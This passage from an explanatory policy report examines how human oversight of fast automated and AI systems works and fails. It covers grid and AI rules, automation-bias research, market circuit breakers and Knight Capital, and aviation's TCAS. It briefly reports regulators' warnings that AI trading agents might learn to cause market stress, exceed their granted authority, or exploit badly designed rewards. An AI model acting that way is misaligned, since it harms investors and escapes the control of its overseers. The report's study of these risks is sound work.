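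The oversight duty would apply much more clearly to a learned system that took over the job of a protective relay, because the draft lists systems that trigger a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs. The duty therefore applies most plainly to some of the fastest systems, which people are least able to oversee, while many slower tools that a person could check are exempt. Even a fast system might be exempt if it has an independent backup, since assessors following the draft would take backups into account.

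None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment moved the start date for high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could therefore install an AI controller in November 2027 and run it unchanged for decades without being subject to Article 14.

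### California's approval rule and Montana's policy rule

California came closest to requiring a human in the loop. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025 to state the legislature's intent to stop AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. Later versions required a person to monitor the system in real time and approve "any plan or action" before execution. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), McNerney argued that the state had no standard approach to oversight and that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans".

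The drafters soon had to address the problem of speed. The March 2025 text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025), exempted an existing automated system if human oversight "would cause an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". The final text of 17 July 2025, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 833*, has a wider exception. If oversight staff find that prior approval is "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency would instead have to review the system's actions periodically, while still monitoring it in real time.

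The staff who make that finding work for the agency that wants to use the system. Such self-assessment may be unreliable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that 198 state bodies answered a survey on high-risk automated decision systems and all reported having none. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the state's broad use of AI.

The bill was also narrower than its title suggests, because it would have applied only to state agencies. It would not have covered the investor-owned utilities that serve most Californians. It probably would not have covered CAISO, the state's main grid operator, either, because CAISO is a nonprofit corporation.

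The California Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0, but the Assembly's appropriations committee held it on 13 August 2026. The bill died when the two-year session ended that month, although GovBuddy's *SB 833*, a legislative tracker, had still listed it as pending on 15 August. The committee may have held the bill because of its cost. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that agencies might together spend tens of millions of dollars a year on compliance. Industry opposition probably mattered less, because it had focused on an incident-reporting duty that McNerney had already removed.

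Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly restricts the state's power to limit how people use computers, but one section requires deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of recognised standards, such as the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The deployer may write it after deploying the system, and the section does not require anyone to approve the system's individual actions.

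The table shows how these rules would treat a system that acts in under a second.

| Rule | What people must do | Could the system comply? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand and monitor the system, and be able to override and stop it | Yes, with a working stop procedure and a trained overseer | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| SB 833, general rule | Monitor in real time and approve each action | No | Not enacted |
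| SB 833, exception | Monitor in real time and review past actions periodically | Yes | Not enacted |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Write a risk management policy | Yes | Enacted in 2025 |

Only the general rule in SB 833 would have barred such a system, and the bill's exception would probably have allowed it. Under Article 14, the overseer of a fast system can prevent its next action but not the one it has just taken. Some actions are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a line that an operator can reconnect a minute later, but others are harder to reverse because a cascade may already have begun.

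### Why watching is hard

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice even though better evidence contradicts it. FirstEnergy's operators made errors of omission in 2003 when they assumed the grid was healthy because no alarms had sounded.

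A related problem is the loss of situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley, who developed the standard account of it, divides it into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. An operator who runs a process by hand keeps all three up to date because the work requires it. A supervisor who watches a machine do the work can read the same screens without forming a picture of the process, and then has to build one from scratch when the machine fails. The supervisor therefore takes longer to diagnose the problem than a manual operator would have.

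The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of hard ones, plus the job of monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. But operators keep their skills by using them, and automation takes away that practice, so they have to take over in the most difficult conditions when they are least prepared. Bainbridge observed that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors will never have had the chance to learn. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to act.

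Her argument also applies to checking decisions. If designers use a computer because it weighs more information faster than a person can, the supervisor can't verify its decisions by repeating the calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The evidence on skill loss is more mixed than Bainbridge's argument might suggest. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument, and a control-room operator's work is mostly thinking of this kind.

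Newer evidence from medicine involves AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the introduction. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of them before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Any loss of skill would have occurred within months of the AI's introduction.

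### Experiments on people who supervise machines

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Some of the student volunteers had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended responses. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Many of the students with the aid also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though they knew their instruments were accurate.

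Imperfect automation can impair the performance of experienced professionals, not just students doing an unfamiliar task. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted when two aircraft would come too close. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lighter mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

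Even a complacent operator can be safer with an AI system than without one. Suppose an operator working alone misses 10 faults in 100, while an AI system alone misses 1 in 100. If the operator becomes complacent and catches only half of the faults the system misses, together they miss 1 in 200. That is 20 times fewer than the operator would miss alone, but only half as many as the system would miss alone. A regulator who assumed a careful operator would catch 90% of the system's misses would expect 1 in 1,000.

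The evidence is mixed on whether a law could make supervisors more careful by holding them accountable. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already tried a similar approach with airline pilots, who more closely resemble the people a law would bind, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this finding came only from a later analysis, and more careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

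These experiments used conventional automation. For AI, the broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person tended to improve results when the person was more accurate than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was more accurate. Few of the tasks resembled control-room work, and average accuracy is a poor guide to rare disasters. Still, the finding is a problem for any law that assumes a human reviewer must make a good system safer.

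### How many reviewers it takes

Even an ideal supervisor can check only so many decisions. The number of reviewers an operating company needs at any moment is at least

actions per hour × review time in hours.

Suppose an AI system proposes 400 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review. That makes 400 × 30 = 12,000 seconds, or 3.33 hours, of reviewing every hour. Three people could not keep up even if they never paused, so the company must put at least four on duty. Filling four positions day and night takes 672 hours of work a week, or 17 full-time staff before holidays and sick leave.

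Four reviewers can handle 480 actions an hour, which is enough for a usual rate of 400. If a storm doubles that rate to 800 for half an hour, the system proposes 400 actions in that time and the reviewers clear 240, leaving 160 in the queue. A new proposal then waits 20 minutes for approval. When the rate returns to 400 an hour, the queue shrinks by only 80 an hour and takes two hours to clear. Many of the delayed actions would be useless by the time they were reviewed.

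Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a backlog of requests for human confirmation on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. According to the company's account, published a few days later, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

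Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and the step had worked in smaller outages. The company chose to rely less on human confirmation by giving the cars more information about power cuts, so that they could proceed more decisively. This is Waymo's own account, and the company had an interest in presenting the trouble as a problem of scale. But the mechanism is the same as in the invented example, and it would be worse on a grid. A single event prompts many requests at once, so a company that staffs for an average day will be short of reviewers in an emergency.

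Staffing needs do not always rule out human review, however. Australia's 30,000 energy bids a day come to 1,250 an hour. At 30 seconds each, they would occupy between 10 and 11 reviewers across the whole market, which an industry of that size can afford. But 30 seconds is too short to judge whether a complex bid is sensible, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything soon stops looking closely.

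A company could instead send only the most consequential actions to a person. If 5% of the 400 actions needed approval, one reviewer could spend three minutes on each of the 20. But if the AI system selects which actions to send, an action that it wrongly rates as harmless never reaches the reviewer. Fixed criteria, such as the number of customers affected, would avoid this problem but miss harmful actions that look small.

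### Whether to require oversight at all

Some critics think oversight mandates do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also argued that the policies make governments more willing to adopt flawed systems, because the human check seems to address every concern. The supervisor can also end up taking the blame for the system's mistakes. Walter, a critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly says, "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

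Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before it may rely on either. Applied to a grid company, this would reverse the usual order, in which the company installs the system and then assigns someone to watch it.

Defenders of oversight now accept much of the criticism. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that overseers miss errors and introduce new ones. They warn that bad design can create an illusion of control, in which people have responsibility but no means of preventing harm. They still see oversight as a critical safeguard, perhaps the final one, because technical measures do not eliminate every risk. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, because a person's presence alone does not show that oversight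 works.

They describe three goals for human oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must notice that a system is wrong even when it appears to be working. In synergy, the person corrects the system's errors and leaves its good decisions alone, so that the two together outperform either alone. The 106 experiments suggest that synergy is rare, so a law that depends on it is risky. Handover is easier, but the person still needs enough time to decide and must have kept up the necessary skills.

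Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight should not depend on one person at a screen. Besides real-time oversight, they propose systemic oversight, in which developers study the system's behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it, and compliance oversight, in which officials enforce rules and contracts. Systemic oversight is the most useful of these for a system that acts in under a second. Engineers could compare thousands of the system's switching decisions with what a conventional controller would have done, and tighten its limits where it did worse. Like SB 833's periodic review, this can prevent a repeat accident more easily than a first one.

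Although the two camps reach different conclusions, both reject oversight that nobody has tested. They disagree about who should bear the risk until it has been tested. Green would keep the system out of use until there is evidence that the oversight works. That is safer if the current service is adequate, but it does harm if tired operators are already making mistakes that the system would avoid.

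A regulator could get much of the evidence cheaply by inserting simulated errors into a system's recommendations during exercises and counting how many the supervisors catch. Airport security services already do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" but sets no such test or minimum score. With such a test, a company would have to show that its supervisors catch errors, and supervisors would have a reason to keep looking because they would expect planted errors.

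A test of this kind would not help when the action is over before the supervisor can see it. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible. Stock exchanges have long dealt with markets that move too fast by automatically halting trading to give people time to think.

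## Automatic trading halts in financial markets

In markets, a circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move past a set threshold. American exchanges adopted their first ones in 1988, after the Dow Jones average of large companies' shares fell 22.6% in one day the previous October. A halt is meant to give buyers time to arrive. Greenwald and Stein (1991) explain in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* that investors who send buy orders during a crash can't know what price they will get. Some who think shares are cheap therefore wait, and prices fall further. During a halt, the exchange can publish the orders it has received, so investors know more before deciding whether to buy.

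Markets now use four main controls of this kind, and they differ in what sets them off and how much they stop.

| Control | What sets it off | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | A large fall in a share index | Trading in all shares |
| Single-stock price band | Orders at a price too far from recent trades | Trades outside the band, then all trading in that share |
| Pre-trade limit | An order that exceeds a firm's preset price, size or capital limit | That order |
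| Kill switch | A decision by the firm or the exchange, or a preset condition | All of one firm's or one program's orders |

The market-wide halt and the price band respond to price movements regardless of who caused them, while the pre-trade limit and the kill switch apply to a particular firm.

In the United States, market-wide trading halts depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. The three thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%, according to the legal news site JD Supra. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. After that, a fall of either size doesn't stop trading, because the market is about to close. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

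### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% below its previous close, then recovered much of the loss within half an hour. This crash shaped most of today's rules, but it did not trigger the market-wide halt, which then required a 10% fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. Their findings are in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

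The May 6 flash crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started to sell 75,000 of them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund could have sold them in one negotiated block or had a person manage the sale. Instead it used a fixed-rule algorithm, with no machine learning, that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

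Tying sales to volume created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would sell 1,800 in the next. If nervous traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, the algorithm would sell 3,600, even though no more investors wanted to own them. The investigators found that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did pass contracts among themselves in this way.

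Between 2:32 and 2:45 the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same period, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The price then fell 1.7% in 15 seconds. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

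At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had built it to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. Afterwards the selling pressure eased, buyers came forward and the price began to recover, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

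The timing suggests that the pause helped, but this is a single episode, and buyers might have returned anyway at such a low price. If the pause did help, it was probably by giving buy orders, many of them from other programs, time to collect before the exchange matched the next sale. People had little time to think, because five seconds is barely long enough to notice that trading has stopped.

Share trading had no equivalent pause, and the worst prices in individual shares came after futures prices had begun to recover. Many automated trading firms had stopped trading because the price moves exceeded their risk limits or made them doubt their data. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The fund's algorithm may not have been the only cause.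 Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating E-mini futures with large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. How much he contributed is still disputed.

### The price-band rule

The SEC approved a first remedy in June 2010, which CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes. Exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. But the halt came only after the extreme trades had happened, and one mistaken trade could trigger it. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down. The SEC's bulletin *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* presents it as a way to prevent such trades.

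The LULD Operating Committee, through which the exchanges run the rule together, publishes the formula for the bands:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage).

For a large company's share trading at around $40, the rule works as follows:

1. A central data system averages the share's trades over the past five minutes. Suppose the average, which becomes the reference price, is $40.
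2. The percentage for large companies' shares above $3 is 5%, and 5% of $40 is $2. The bands are therefore $38 and $42, and no exchange may carry out a trade outside them.
3. Heavy selling brings the lowest price at which anyone offers the share down to $38, and too few people want to buy at that price. The share enters a "limit state", and a 15-second clock starts.
4. If buyers take everything on offer at $38 within the 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues.
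5. Otherwise the exchange where the share has its main listing declares a five-minute pause, which applies everywhere. It can extend the pause by another five minutes before trading resumes.

The bands move with the share's price. If its trades drift down to an average of $39, that becomes the new reference price because the change is more than 1%, and the lower band falls to $37.05. A share can therefore lose far more than 5% in an hour without a pause if it falls gradually. The bands depend on how fast the price falls, whereas the market-wide halt depends on the total fall since the day before. Smaller companies' shares usually have bands of 10%, or $36 and $44 for a share at $40. Large companies' bands also widen to 10% in the last 25 minutes of the day.

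The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 trading pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Roughly nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. About 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands. The rule is triggered often, but no one can tell from these counts how many crashes it prevented, because every US exchange has the same bands and there is no market without them for comparison.

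### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

Price bands offer less protection when one firm's software goes wrong across many shares at once. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

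Knight had written new code for a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician installed it on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated it. Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it kept sending out small orders because Power Peg could no longer detect that the customers' orders were complete.

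Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The prices of 37 of those stocks moved by more than 10%. A move that large does not necessarily trigger a halt if it takes much longer than five minutes.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but the e-mails were not set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading, but they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those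 as well.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but had not connected it to the program that sent the orders. The program built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a connected limit could have stopped it in about a second.

The SEC already required controls of this kind. Its Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would:

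- take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
- exceed set limits on price or size
- appear to duplicate another order

The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses nearly bankrupted Knight.

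The Market Access Rule applies regardless of how software makes its decisions, so it covers orders from a learned system as fully as it covered those from Power Peg. That makes it a promising model for governing AI decision-makers. But Knight broke the rule more than a year after it took effect, and its compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what might go wrong in the order program or which controls were missing.

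A kill switch might have saved Knight much of the money, but only if someone had decided to use it. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever the program has bought.

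### Whether halts help

Before 2020, trading in the United States had stopped market-wide only once under these rules, on 27 October 1997, according to Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*. The thresholds were then falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. After the first halt, the index reached the second threshold in less than half an hour of trading, and the market closed early. The SEC approved wider thresholds the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading* reports a concern that the old ones stopped trading too soon and might cause panic selling. By then the Dow was near 9,000, so 350 points was a fall of less than 4%.

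Fear of a trading halt can push prices towards the threshold that triggers it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an index has fallen 5% and trading stops at 7%. An investor who needs cash that day sells immediately because she fears she won't be able to sell later. Her sale lowers prices, which makes a halt more likely and gives other investors the same reason to hurry. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows that a halt can in theory make prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with a more recent model.

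China's experience in January 2016 closely matched the theory. Its new breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the new rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Both times, the index fell the remaining two percentage points within a few minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the breaker from 8 January and acknowledged a magnet effect. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, including worries about the currency, so the breaker was not the only cause. However, its thresholds were close together and low enough to be reached on an ordinary bad day.

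Studies of individual shares disagree about whether prices speed up as they near a limit. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that in Taiwan, where shares could not move more than 7% in a day, prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction and then trades again. The difference makes sense if traders rush mainly because they fear being unable to trade for a long time.

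The four American halts of March 2020 also count against a strong magnet effect. All four, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, came at the 7% threshold as the pandemic spread. The index never fell as far as 13%, although it finished 16 March down 12%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were partly judging their own rule, but the contrast with China is large. Shares kept falling on some of those days, but this does not count against the halts, because investors had real bad news to take in and a halt can only give them time to do so.

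The price bands worked much less well on 24 August 2015. Share prices fell steeply at the opening, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Most of the trouble was in the funds. Such a fund owns a basket of shares, and its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many shares in the baskets had not opened or were halted. The halts made sense for each share, but with so many prices missing, traders could not tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss. They cut back their trading, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

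*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019), a more general study of the American single-stock pauses, found that a pause helps the market settle on a new price but leaves volatility and trading costs higher afterwards than they would otherwise have been. Overall, the evidence favours halts that are rare and end quickly. A regulator who set the thresholds lower to be safe could well make the market less stable.

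### Slowing trade instead of stopping it

An exchange can also slow trading all the time instead of stopping it in a crisis. A speed bump does this by delaying orders for a fixed, very short time. The best-known speed bump belongs to IEX, an American exchange that delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through a coil of optical fibre. This gives IEX time to detect price changes elsewhere and adjust the orders it already holds before a faster trader can take advantage of the old price.

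Speed bumps do not always help the wider market. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) examines a speed bump that traders on a Canadian exchange could avoid by using certain types of order. It protected firms that quoted prices on that exchange, but trading costs rose across the whole market.

Most exchanges match each order as soon as it arrives, so the first trader to react to news gets the best price. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose batch auctions instead, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. If one trader is a thousandth of a second faster than another, that trader wins every time under continuous trading. In a batch auction, the head start matters only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of a second of the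 interval, which happens 1% of the time. Otherwise both orders enter the same auction and compete on price.

The three economists also measured how the race for speed affected trading when E-mini futures and a fund that follows the same index had different prices. Traders could profit from these differences by buying one and selling the other. In 2005 the opportunities typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second, and by 2011 they lasted only 7. The profit from each had hardly changed, although traders had spent heavily to be first.

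Exchanges have had little reason to adopt batch auctions, since many of their customers want to trade immediately and can go elsewhere. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long matched orders in batches, moved to continuous trading in March 2020. Australia's electricity market already works much like a batch auction, collecting bids and settling on a result every five minutes.

Neither method gives a person time to review a trade, since even a tenth of a second is far too short. The methods do reduce the reward for being fastest, one of the pressures that lead firms to remove people from decisions. A regulator could choose a longer interval, but investors would then have to wait longer to trade.

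### What supervisors have said about AI agents

Financial supervisors have started to ask whether these controls will work for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions on their own. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. A year later, in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank told a parliamentary committee that the risks from advanced AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more of it.

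The Bank's most detailed statement on trading came in June 2026, when deputy governor Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. Her main concern is herding, where many agents respond in the same way to the same event. They could all sell at once and turn a fall in prices into a crash. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design make herding more likely.

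Breeden also asks whether new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, are needed to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash, but she does not propose them. She is more definite about human review, saying that a human in the loop for every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic".

Britain's conduct regulator, the FCA, takes a similar view of the pace of change. "Legislation will never keep up," says its chief executive, Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. He expects AI agents to support trading in wholesale markets and wants it to remain clear who is accountable for the results. The FCA is exploring its own AI agents as a "first responder" that would help it monitor those markets faster.

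In January 2026, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, published Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which lists trade execution agents among the types of AI agent that brokers are beginning to explore. These agents devise trading strategies and carry out the trades. Ruppert warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, that its reasoning may be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward could lead it to harm investors. The post adds no new requirements, and FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as they do to other technology. In the European Union, the markets regulator ESMA has confirmed that a trading algorithm that meets the legal definition of an AI system must comply with further requirements, according to Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026).

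It is hard to tell how far agents have spread. Euronext cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms said they were using agentic AI. This figure is compatible with Breeden's account, because it includes firms that use agents to summarise research as well as firms that let them trade. At least some agents can reach live accounts. Chmiel (2026) reports in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* that at least ten brokers had connected AI agents to clients' accounts by the time the FCA published its review of AI in retail finance in July 2026. The review relied mainly on existing rules.

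### What a halt presupposes

A halt needs a trigger that a machine can measure. Share prices work well because exchanges publish them many times a second and everyone accepts them. But a price threshold detects only large moves. The pattern that Eschenbaum reported in Australian battery bids would raise electricity prices on many evenings, but too little to trigger any price band. Many AI agents all selling within a few seconds would be much easier to detect.

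A trading halt also requires somebody with authority over every place where trading could continue. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares under its own rules, but other exchanges did not have to follow, and orders went to venues with even fewer buyers. The current price bands apply to all American exchanges, but no regulator could impose the same halt on agents that trade shares in New York, bonds in London and cryptocurrencies on a platform with no clear jurisdiction.

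The pause itself must do little harm. An investor who cannot sell for 15 minutes may lose money but still owns the shares when trading resumes, and most trades can wait that long. A hospital can't postpone its use of electricity in the same way.

Longer halts are useful largely because they give people time to check the news, look for errors in their software and decide whether to buy. The exchanges had to consider this when they planned overnight trading, which ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports would start on 6 December 2026. Between April and June, overnight trades at brokers and private venues made up only 0.8% of the total. The overnight rules in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore differ from the daytime ones. The price bands are 20% wide on each side, and trading does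 not pause automatically when a share reaches one. A share that was priced at $40 at both times the exchange uses to calculate the bands can trade between $32 and $48 all night. The exchange can still declare a halt, but it then lasts until the night session ends, when more buyers and sellers are likely to be around.

AI agents could weaken this condition even in the daytime. If the agents that caused a fall send the same orders again after 15 minutes, the halt has only delayed the problem. To prevent this, staff at the firms running the agents would need to understand what the agents were doing and change their instructions within that time. Knight's engineers had three times as long to fix their program, and their changes made it worse.

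After a halt, trading has to restart in an orderly way. On 24 August 2015, many funds were halted again almost as soon as they resumed trading, because they reopened at prices that did not reflect the orders waiting to trade. The exchanges have since changed the procedure so that a share stays paused until an auction can match the waiting orders within a set price range. If it can't, the exchange widens the range and tries again.

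## Aviation rules on when the machine has authority

An airliner cannot pause in flight the way an exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes, so aviation regulators have had to decide whose instruction a crew follows when a person and a machine disagree. Usually the person's decision prevails. In a few situations regulators have chosen machine authority, which means an automatic system's instruction or action takes precedence over a person's.

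A machine has authority when it can limit what a pilot does or when the pilot has a duty to obey it. Advice, such as a suggested route around a storm, lacks this authority because the pilot may ignore it. So does an autopilot, which may fly for hours but which the pilot can disconnect at any moment. On Airbus's modern airliners, the flight computers in normal operation will not bank the aircraft past a set angle, however far the pilot pushes the stick. The best-documented case of a duty to obey is a system that prevents collisions.

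### How TCAS works

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last resort when they fail. Congress required it on some aircraft in US airspace after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains the steps in FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the accident described below:

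1. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft. From the replies it works out their distance, height and closing speed.
2. It estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, which is roughly distance ÷ closing speed.
3. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory when that time drops below 48 seconds. The crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre yet.
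4. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.
5. It keeps recalculating. It can call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the instruction.

TCAS is fixed-rule automation, and in most aircraft it does not touch the controls, so a pilot still has to carry out the instruction.

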